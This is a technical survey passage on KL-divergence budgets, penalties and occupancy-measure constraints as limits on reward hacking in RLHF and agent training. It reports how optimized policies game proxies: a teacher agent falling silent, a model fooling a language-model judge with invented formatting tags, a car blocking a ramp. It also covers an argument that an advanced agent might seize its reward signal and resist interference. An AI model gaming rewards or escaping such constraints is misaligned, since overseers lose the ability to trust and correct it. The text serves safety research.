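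Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, not the exact value, as many papers had assumed. Their proof assumes finitely many possible responses and no tied scores. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate when every response is very unlikely but can be far too high when one is common. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* extends the bound to infinite sets of responses and to tied scores, provided that responses with the same score keep their base proportions. The formula is exact if scores are continuous and no two responses share a score.

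For n = 4, the bound is ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats. A planner that draws four options and keeps the best at each of 40 steps therefore diverges by at most about 25 nats over the run. It draws 160 options in all. To reach the same bound by choosing among complete runs, it would have to take the best of about 300 billion. Beirami and colleagues prove the general rule for text that a model generates in blocks, choosing the best of n candidates for each block. The total divergence is at most the single-block bound times the expected number of blocks, regardless of how unfinished text is scored.

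A total KL divergence of 25 nats allows the harmful sequence in up to 93% of runs, but the actual risk can be much lower. Suppose each step has two equally common options and the proxy always favours the harmful one. Best-of-4 then takes the harmful option 15 times out of 16, so the planner completes the harmful sequence in 7.6% of runs. The planner's true KL divergence is 0.46 nats a step, or 18 in total, which shows only that the probability is below about 68%. The max-divergence is higher, at 25 nats, but it gives an upper bound of 7.6%, equal to the actual probability.

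Auditors can sometimes estimate the total divergence without knowing the probabilities. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure that keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed score threshold. This procedure is a quantilizer with q equal to the chance that a draw passes. If it stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's KL divergence. By the chain rule, an auditor who logs the number of draws at each step can add these estimates over the run.

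### When a small divergence buys a huge score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a learned reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy under this objective multiplies each whole sequence's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the sequence's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. If all rewards lie within a range R, no density ratio can exceed exp(R/β), so at the optimum even a KL penalty limits how much more likely any event can become. Most reward models, however, have no such range built in.

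*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines unbounded rewards, treating the proxy as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no gain in true utility.

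This construction is the same as the occasional disaster, except that the rare event is an enormous proxy score instead of a harm. Suppose the error in the proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy. A new policy raises the chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, and otherwise behaves normally. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, while its divergence from the base policy is only 0.0003 nats. If it instead aims for errors above one billion, it gets the same gain by producing them in one run in 100 million, and the divergence falls to less than a millionth of a nat. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, errors above one million are so rare under the base policy that the first policy's divergence would be about 10 nats.

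In this result, true utility stays flat because its own tail is light. Kwa and colleagues show that, under this condition, the change in average utility approaches zero as the KL divergence does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that if a score's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average can rise by at most σ√(2·KL). For a divergence of 0.0003 nats, that limit is 0.024σ.

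The proof makes the KL divergence of the whole trajectory small, so the average per action is at least as small. Measuring KL divergence between occupancy measures, the shares of time that policies spend in each state, does not remove the weakness. A cap on the density ratio blocks this construction, because the policy above makes extreme errors ten trillion times as likely as usual, but the cap does not guarantee a gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues also studied sampling from the base distribution only when the proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises.

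It is uncertain how often real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found roughly normal scores, which suggests light tails. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, and the best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. Using it in 1% of replies would raise the average score by about 0.02 but add 13 nats of divergence, because the sequence was so improbable. These models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

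Light tails alone do not guarantee safety. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but is largest for mediocre outcomes. Selecting for very high proxy scores then yields only mediocre outcomes with large positive errors. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments with apparently light-tailed reward models still found that true quality fell under heavy optimization.

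The policies in the theorem are also only one family among many that score well, and training may never find them. A bounded reward rules them out. But financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the trading program's rewards would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on robot control, treats the case where the proxy's error has a known limit. It considers policies that multiply base probabilities by exp(βQ), where Q is a learned estimate of an action's value and β sets how strongly the policy follows it. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, which rules out heavy-tailed errors, the resulting policy diverges by at most 2βε nats from the one that accurate values would produce. The same limit holds for max-divergence, so it adds over steps. With βε = 0.1, the total over 40 steps is at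 most 8 nats, so the errors can make a sequence at most about 3,000 times as likely as it would be with accurate values.

Dong and colleagues also found that an ordinary KL penalty may not keep the divergence near its target, because strong signals from the value estimate can overwhelm it. Their method adjusts the penalty's weight during training to hold the total divergence to a set budget. The trajectory is the series of sampling steps that turns random noise into a single robot action, and the KL divergence over the whole series is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the finished action. On 50 simulated tasks, the method succeeded 68% of the time, against 46% for the best alternative. This is good evidence that a total KL budget protects average performance from errors in the value estimate, but weak evidence about rare disasters, since an average success rate would hardly change if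 the robot did something terrible in one run in a thousand.

The table compares the measures for a harmful sequence with base probability b. The last two columns take b = 10⁻¹².

| Measure | How steps combine | Bound on the system's probability p | Highest p for a total of 1 nat | Largest total that keeps p below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The total is the expected sum, with or without dependence | p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ D | 4.3% | 0.02 nats |
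| Rényi divergence, order 2 | Adds for independent steps; caps add under dependence | √(eᴰb) | 1.6 in a million | 13.8 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | One plus the divergence multiplies for independent steps; caps on it multiply under dependence | √((1 + χ²)b) | 1.6 in a million (χ² = 1.72, equivalent to 1 nat at order 2) | 1 + χ² = 1 million |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | As for order 2 | (eᴰb)^0.9 | 4 in 100 billion | 20.0 nats |
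| Max-divergence | Adds for independent steps; caps add under dependence | eᴰb | 2.7 in a trillion | 20.7 nats |

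## How an agent spends a total budget, and what the budget is measured from

A cap on the total divergence of a run lets the agent choose when to diverge. If a change in behaviour sustains itself, the agent can diverge near the start to make the change and benefit from it until the end. The cap's effect also depends on the reference from which developers measure divergence. This reference is usually a learned model of trusted behaviour, which can differ from the behaviour itself, and some training methods replace the reference partway through.

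### A teacher that falls silent

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (word fragments).

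Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. The team could not find a penalty that worked, because a weak one stopped mattering once the agent found a high-scoring strategy and a strong one kept the agent from learning at all. Instead, they gave the agent a budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence for the whole episode. At each token, the network set what share of the remaining budget to use, and the program blended the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's so that the divergence matched that amount. The team trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

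With 20 nats, the teacher soon sent only empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Empty messages use few tokens, so more of these rewards fitted into an episode. The agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. Most of the nats it used went on the first few messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted further silence, so staying silent used almost none. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but agents with that budget used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

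GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had less room to optimize, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points:

| Pair of teachers | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
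| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

### The price of a lasting change

Suppose that one teacher in 1,000 starts a conversation in a mood that keeps them silent throughout. An agent that always adopts this mood uses ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of its budget, however long the conversation is. Now suppose instead that teachers have no such moods, and each message independently has a 1% chance of being empty. Leaving forty messages in a row empty then uses 184 nats. The same total budget can therefore permit a change that lasts once the agent has made it, but forbid one that the agent must make again in every message.

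Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256 tokens, about 0.04 nats per token, yet it led to more empty messages. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence, because a per-token average falls as runs get longer, even if the agent spends nearly all of each run in the altered state.

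This advice concerns averages. A cap of 0.04 nats at every token would be stricter. But if a one-in-1,000 action starts the switch, an agent with 50 opportunities to take it could still succeed in about 64% of runs.

A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argued that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but puts little pressure on long-term plans, so a model can still produce fluent reasoning that leads it to game its reward.

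### Why an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues proved that even an ideal imitator leaves a gap, so replacing Mixtral, an imperfect model of how teachers talk, with a better imitator would not fully solve the problem. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every prediction rule that a program can express and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the rule's program in bits. It updates these weights as it observes trusted people's actions, and its prediction is the weighted average of all the rules' predictions.

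The proof uses an event that has never happened but that a short program could recognize, such as the first time an action would probably send an email to the White House. It has four steps:

1. For every rule in the average, there is a modified copy that follows the original until the event happens and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. If the extra instructions take k bits, the copy starts with at least 2⁻ᵏ times the original's weight.
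2. Until the event happens, the original and its copy make identical predictions. No amount of observation can change their relative weights.
3. When the event happens, the modified copies together therefore hold at least 2⁻ᵏ of the total weight. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.
4. An agent that now switches to the high-reward policy has a density ratio of at most 2ᵏ, and a KL divergence of at most k bits, for the rest of the run.

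The k bits cover a description of the event, the reward function, a number that sets how close to optimal the policy must be, and a fixed amount of code for searching through plans. The length of the run matters only because stating it takes a few bits. Before the event, the agent can imitate, which by the chain rule leaves the whole budget for later.

More training data barely helps, because there is always another simple event that has not happened yet. For example, "the clock has just reached step one trillion" is a new event with a short description. More data can make the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues show that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

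Step 4 limits every density ratio, so a max-divergence cap of k bits would not stop the agent either. The stricter measures of the previous section protect against rare disasters only if those disasters are also rare under the reference. Here the reference is the imitator, which assigns too much probability to the dangerous policy.

The theorem proves that a policy with near-maximal reward fits within the budget, but not that training would find the policy or that the policy would do harm. The paper argues separately that an advanced agent might get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. The required budget may also be large. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above the 10 and 20 nats in the experiment. But an agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token would use 693 nats after about 70,000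 tokens.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The problem can arise without an exotic event. Suppose that a person never takes some action, an imitator takes it once in 200 decisions, and an agent behaves exactly like the imitator. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

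KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. Training an imitator to predict people keeps people's divergence from the imitator small. This training penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but only lightly for allowing something they never do. Max-divergence does obey the triangle inequality, but using it requires a limit on how much more likely the imitator is than people to take any given action, and ordinary training provides no such limit.

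Cohen and colleagues suspect that their own agents show this gap. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents moved further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them. The argument is informal, since nobody counted such conversations.

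Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. It does obey the triangle inequality, but it makes a worse limit. The paper proves that under such a cap, only actions that maximize expected reward become more probable, even if the reference is the trusted policy. A cap of 5 percentage points lets the agent carry out its reward-maximizing plan in 5% of runs, however rare that plan is among people.

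### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) underestimates the probability of each action instead. It keeps only the leading models of the person it copies. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act.

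As long as the true model is among the leaders, this pessimistic imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. The same behaviour has a larger density ratio when measured from a smaller base probability, so an agent that stays within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the person, even without a triangle inequality. No finite budget allows an action that the person would never take. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the leaders is at most α divided by its starting weight.

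In a toy simulation, an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 possible models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, each with about 12,300 client requests, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, which permits endless requests at a falling rate, and the bound grows with the cube of 1/α. For the travel agency, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The theorem therefore does not explain the small number of requests in the experiment. The guarantee also requires that the true model be among the candidates and that developers set α well below that model's starting weight, which they would have to estimate.

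The amount of computation required is a further obstacle, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate such an imitator with language models. They suggest that using several models together might be a start, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the set might miss an important hypothesis. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a computable method of this kind. It picks one of k models at random, samples an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. With three models and s = 2, an output that only one of them could produce is never accepted. After a set number of rejections, the method returns nothing.

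A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the paper's plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if past rewards are a guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader thought that rewards remain a guide in more situations than behaviour does, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led there. The paper accepts part of this objection. It expects "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance, but no way to reach the best that an unrestricted agent could do.

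Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, treat novelty as a warning instead of setting a divergence budget. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to −L, a large negative number. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from anything new. In an unprecedented situation, it cannot rule out a simple rule under which every later reward is −L. This kind of uncertainty lets an agent exploit a Bayesian imitator, but here it lowers the agent's expected reward, and a trusted mentor takes over once that falls to −1 or below.

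The paper proves that the optimizing part of the agent will never be the first to cause an event that a k-bit program can recognize, if L is at least 2ᵏ times a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, which also doubles the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety. Like the pessimistic imitator, the design is not computable, needs mentors, and blocks good surprises along with bad ones. It also does not stop the agent from building a successor without the safeguard.

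### From ideal imitators to real models

A trained network differs greatly from Solomonoff induction. Some researchers think that neural networks generalize well because they approximate it, and Ebtekar and Cohen cite several recent papers on the tendency of large networks to favour simple explanations. But the proof requires more than a preference for simple rules. It requires an imitator that keeps every modified copy among its hypotheses, at a weight that data cannot reduce. A trained network keeps no explicit list of hypotheses, and its behaviour after an unprecedented event depends on how it happens to generalize. The claim that more data barely helps may therefore not apply to trained networks.

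The experiment supports part of the argument. Mixtral assigned noticeable probability to a simple pattern, silence, that real teachers would hardly ever follow, and the agent found and amplified it. The experiment did not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The evidence comes from one task, six agents and a base model from 2023. The agents trained only one layer on top of that model, so they had little capacity for elaborate plans.

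A reader in the LessWrong discussion offered an explanation that does not depend on ideal induction. Image classifiers have adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly in a way that produces a confident wrong answer. A KL budget similarly lets an optimizer search for weak points near the base model. The reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. By the data-processing inequality, summaries of two models' transcripts cannot diverge more than the transcripts do, so the extra penalty would help only if it used a separate, better model of ordinary summaries.

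### When the reference moves

So far the reference has stayed fixed, but *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that it may also be the policy from just before the latest update. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) works this way, looking for the best new policy within a set KL divergence of the current one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) replaces this constraint with ratio clipping. For each sampled action, it divides the new probability by the old one and stops rewarding increases in that ratio past a limit such as 1.2. Other samples in the same update can still push the ratio further, so clipping discourages large steps but does not strictly prevent them.

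These methods keep training stable, because the data from the old policy says little about a very different one. They do not limit how far many updates can go. Suppose that a policy draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the mean by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/2, so a limit of 0.01 nats allows a move of 0.14. After 100 such moves in the same direction, the mean has shifted by 14.1, and the policy is 14.1²/2 = 100 nats from where it started. In general, T updates of d nats each give

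(Tδ)²/2 = T² · δ²/2 = T²d

The chain rule would give only 1 nat for 100 decisions of 0.01 nats each, because it measures every decision from the same base. Here, a proxy with a consistent error pushes every update in the same direction, so the distances add up and the divergence grows with the square of the total distance. If the updates went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the expected divergence would also be 1 nat.

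The total divergence can exceed even T²d. Suppose an action has a base probability of 10⁻¹², and each update raises that probability as far as a limit of 0.01 nats allows. The probability is 0.05% after one update, 0.6% after two and about half after twelve, and it reaches 1 within 24. The limits on the individual updates add up to at most 0.24 nats, but the final policy is 27.6 nats from the original.

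A cap on max-divergence works better over repeated updates because the logarithms of the density ratios add. If every update kept each ratio below 1.2, making that action certain would take at least 152 updates. But language-model training often clips the ratio at each token separately. If the ratio is 1.2 at every token of a 1,000-token reply, the whole reply can become 10⁷⁹ times as likely in one update.

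### Resetting or dropping the reference

Many developers combine clipping with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, and some now reset that model during training. The effect of resetting follows from the formula of Korbak and colleagues, in which the best policy multiplies each sequence's base probability by exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference and training starts again, the factor becomes exp(2r/β), and after i rounds it is exp(ir/β). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this equals a single round with the penalty reduced to β/i. If the proxy scores are normally distributed under the original model, i rounds end i² times as far from it as one round does, so the T²d rule applies here too.

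In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA used resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer. In long runs, the KL term came to dominate the training objective and the policy hardly changed. Sometimes the divergence spiked, or scores on programming problems collapsed. The team then replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, restarted the optimizer and continued, through eight successive runs. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. Programs checked most of the answers, so the policy had fewer errors in the proxy to exploit than it would have had with a learned reward model.

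Resets also helped with a learned reward model. Ackermann and colleagues trained four small models to summarize online posts and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78% for one model, from 69% to 76% for another, and from 54% to 70% for a third. The fourth stayed at 82%. Lowering the penalty while keeping the reference fixed did not produce the same gain, although in theory both methods have the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to continued training between resets, which settles the policy in regions where small changes barely affect the score and where the reward model is more accurate. The formula for the optimum therefore describes where repeated resets lead if training goes far enough, but real runs may stop well short of that.

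Other developers drop the reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several papers that report better performance without KL regularization. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even then, each update stays within a small KL divergence of the previous policy. It also reports that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of a model's stored weights unchanged, against at most 19% for supervised fine-tuning. These findings do not mean that behaviour stays close to the original. Some weights appear unchanged partly because the number format is too coarse to record tiny changes, and most of the effect disappeared at a higher learning rate.

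Whether dropping the reference does damage depends heavily on the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with either a program or a small language model judging the answers:

| Training method | True accuracy, program as judge | True accuracy, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
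| KL penalty, fixed reference | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With the program as judge, the KL penalty made almost no difference. With the language model as judge and no penalty, accuracy fell far below its starting level. In similar runs with a smaller model, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularization, which steers training away from policies whose scores change sharply when they are adjusted slightly, did best in both columns without a limit on distance from the original model. Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper also warns that the method could fail if the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

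*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes a constraint that changes continuously. The reference model makes small corrections to the policy's outputs, so the constraint tightens when outputs get worse and loosens when they improve. In dialogue and coding tasks, rewards rose substantially and training stayed stable, even as the policies moved far from the original model.

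A model can get worse in other ways even when its reward is high and its training is stable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems with mild to aggressive settings, and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models diverged from their starting point. A developer who resets or drops the reference model can still log divergence from the original model to detect drift that the limit on each update misses.

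## How small changes in actions lead to very different states

An insulin pump that gives slightly too little insulin each time never gives an unusual dose, but the patient's blood sugar can climb to levels that ordinary treatment almost never produces. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show this in *Correlated Proxies*, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Their true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy reward prioritized the cost of insulin. The base policy imitated a standard controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. An optimized policy chose nearly the same doses, only slightly smaller on average, but typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range.

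In a toy model, glucose rises or falls by one unit at each step. A rise is 50% likely under the base policy and 55% likely under a biased policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, glucose is at least 100 units above its starting level in about half of the biased policy's runs, but in fewer than one in 1,000 of the base policy's.

Nothing in this model pushes glucose back towards normal. If the body corrected most of each error before the next dose, the same bias would shift the level only slightly. The effect of a small change in actions therefore depends on the environment, and comparing action probabilities at each step does not take the environment into account.

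### Comparing states instead of actions

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time, usually discounted, that it spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[sum over t of γᵗ · 1(state s and action a at step t)]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the system is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Equivalently, if a run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, μ(s, a) is the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a when the run stops.

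A policy's average discounted reward is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure. So if rewards add up over steps, two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average discounted reward, even if their individual runs look very different.

### A lower bound on true reward

Designers often choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary conditions, as higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in normal traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions in the base policy's occupancy measure. Under this definition, the proxy can take any value in states that the base policy never visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

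Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

ΔR/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ΔP/σₚ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

ΔR is the new policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. ΔP and σₚ are the same quantities for the proxy, which developers can measure. In the last term, χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, and 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain.

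The proof puts both rewards on a common scale and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remaining error has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a different occupancy measure can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

The largest possible guarantee is smaller for a weaker proxy, despite the factor 1/r. The right side is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this multiplier is 0.27 for r = 0.5 and 0.63 for r = 0.9.

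The theorem leads to a training objective, the proxy reward minus σₚ√(1 − r²) · √χ². A policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective also earns more true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which no policy scores higher than the base policy, even though one exists that earns more true reward. The theorem also requires the new policy to visit only state-action pairs that the base policy sometimes visits, so it gives no guarantee for strategies that use new ones. For a learned proxy, r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward.

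### Why penalties on actions give no such bound

RLHF usually penalizes the divergence between action distributions, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this form can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their result covers any strictly increasing function of the discounted average of an f-divergence with continuous f, such as KL or chi-squared. For each such penalty and each r between 0 and 1, some environment has a policy that improves the penalized proxy but lowers the true reward.

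The counterexample has four states, which can stand for the conditions of insulin patients. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, two of these conditions each take up 37.5% of the time and never change. The true and proxy rewards are both +1 in one and both −1 in the other. The remaining 25% of the time goes to patients who nearly all start with healthy glucose, which has a true reward of +1 but a proxy reward of −1 because insulin costs money. High glucose has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of +1. Skipping a single dose moves a patient permanently from healthy to high glucose.

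The base policy skips 1% of doses for healthy patients, and a changed policy skips 2%:

| | Base policy | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of skipping a dose | 1% | 2% |
| Discounted time with healthy glucose | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Discounted time with high glucose | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Average proxy reward | 0 | +0.083 |
| Average true reward | 0 | −0.083 |

The average KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.0003 nats, so a KL penalty would need a weight of more than 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. If γ is 0.999 and the chances of skipping are 0.1% and 0.2%, the rewards barely change, but the average divergence falls to about a tenth of its previous value. The weight would then have to be about 2,600, so no fixed weight works for every horizon.

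The occupancy penalty does reject the changed policy. Neither reward depends on the action, so we only need to compare the time spent in each state. The chi-squared divergence is 0.028, so the penalty is √0.75 × √0.028, or 0.144, which is larger than the proxy gain of 0.083.

The impossibility result shows that any fixed penalty fails if the horizon is long enough. It does not rule out limiting the total divergence of a run instead. In the example, the discounted total is about 0.03 nats for both values of γ. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the occupancy measures cannot exceed this total. All rewards here lie between −1 and +1, so Pinsker's inequality implies that the true reward can fall by at most 0.26. Limiting the total gives some protection when rewards have a known range, although the bound is three times the actual loss.

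### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments with hackable proxies:

- **Traffic:** Some of the cars on a motorway and its on-ramp are automated. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is a short commute. Without a penalty, an automated car stops on the ramp forever, which blocks the cars behind it but lets motorway traffic flow freely.
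- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin, as described above.
- **Chat:** A 1.4-billion-parameter language model optimizes a small reward model, while a much larger one stands in for the true reward.
- **Gridworld:** A robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

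The team could not compute the divergence between occupancy measures directly during training, so they trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the states and actions of the two policies. The discriminator's output approximates the logarithm of the density ratio.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Each penalty uses the weight that worked best.

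| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Better of two action penalties | Chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |
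| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The two action penalties, KL and chi-squared, prevented the worst reward hacking on every task, but neither beat the base policy on glucose. On the pandemic task, the KL penalty beat the base policy by 0.06, no more than the standard deviation between runs, and the chi-squared penalty did slightly worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty beat the base policy on both tasks, and on glucose it recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward.

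The traffic results give weaker support, because the action penalties did nearly as well there and a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached only −2.18. The comparison also overstates how well every method would do in practice, because the team used the true reward to pick the best weight, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, returned to the same five environments with a sharper bound. They assume that the true reward is the worst one consistent with a correlation of r. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the base policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst-case change in true reward on the same scale is

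r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

For the four-state example, this gives −0.083, which equals the actual loss, while Theorem 5.1 gives −0.12. Policies trained on the new objective had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier occupancy penalty.

Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method trained its discriminator too little, so some policies still spent time in states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the proxy's correlation guarantees nothing. More training reduced the problem. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits, but the team warns that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

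### From single replies to multi-turn agents

In the chat test, the two kinds of penalty are identical because the model receives a prompt, replies once, and the episode ends, so the policy doesn't affect which states it faces. For KL divergence, they are also identical if each token counts as a separate action and the penalty sums the discounted divergences, because the state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce.

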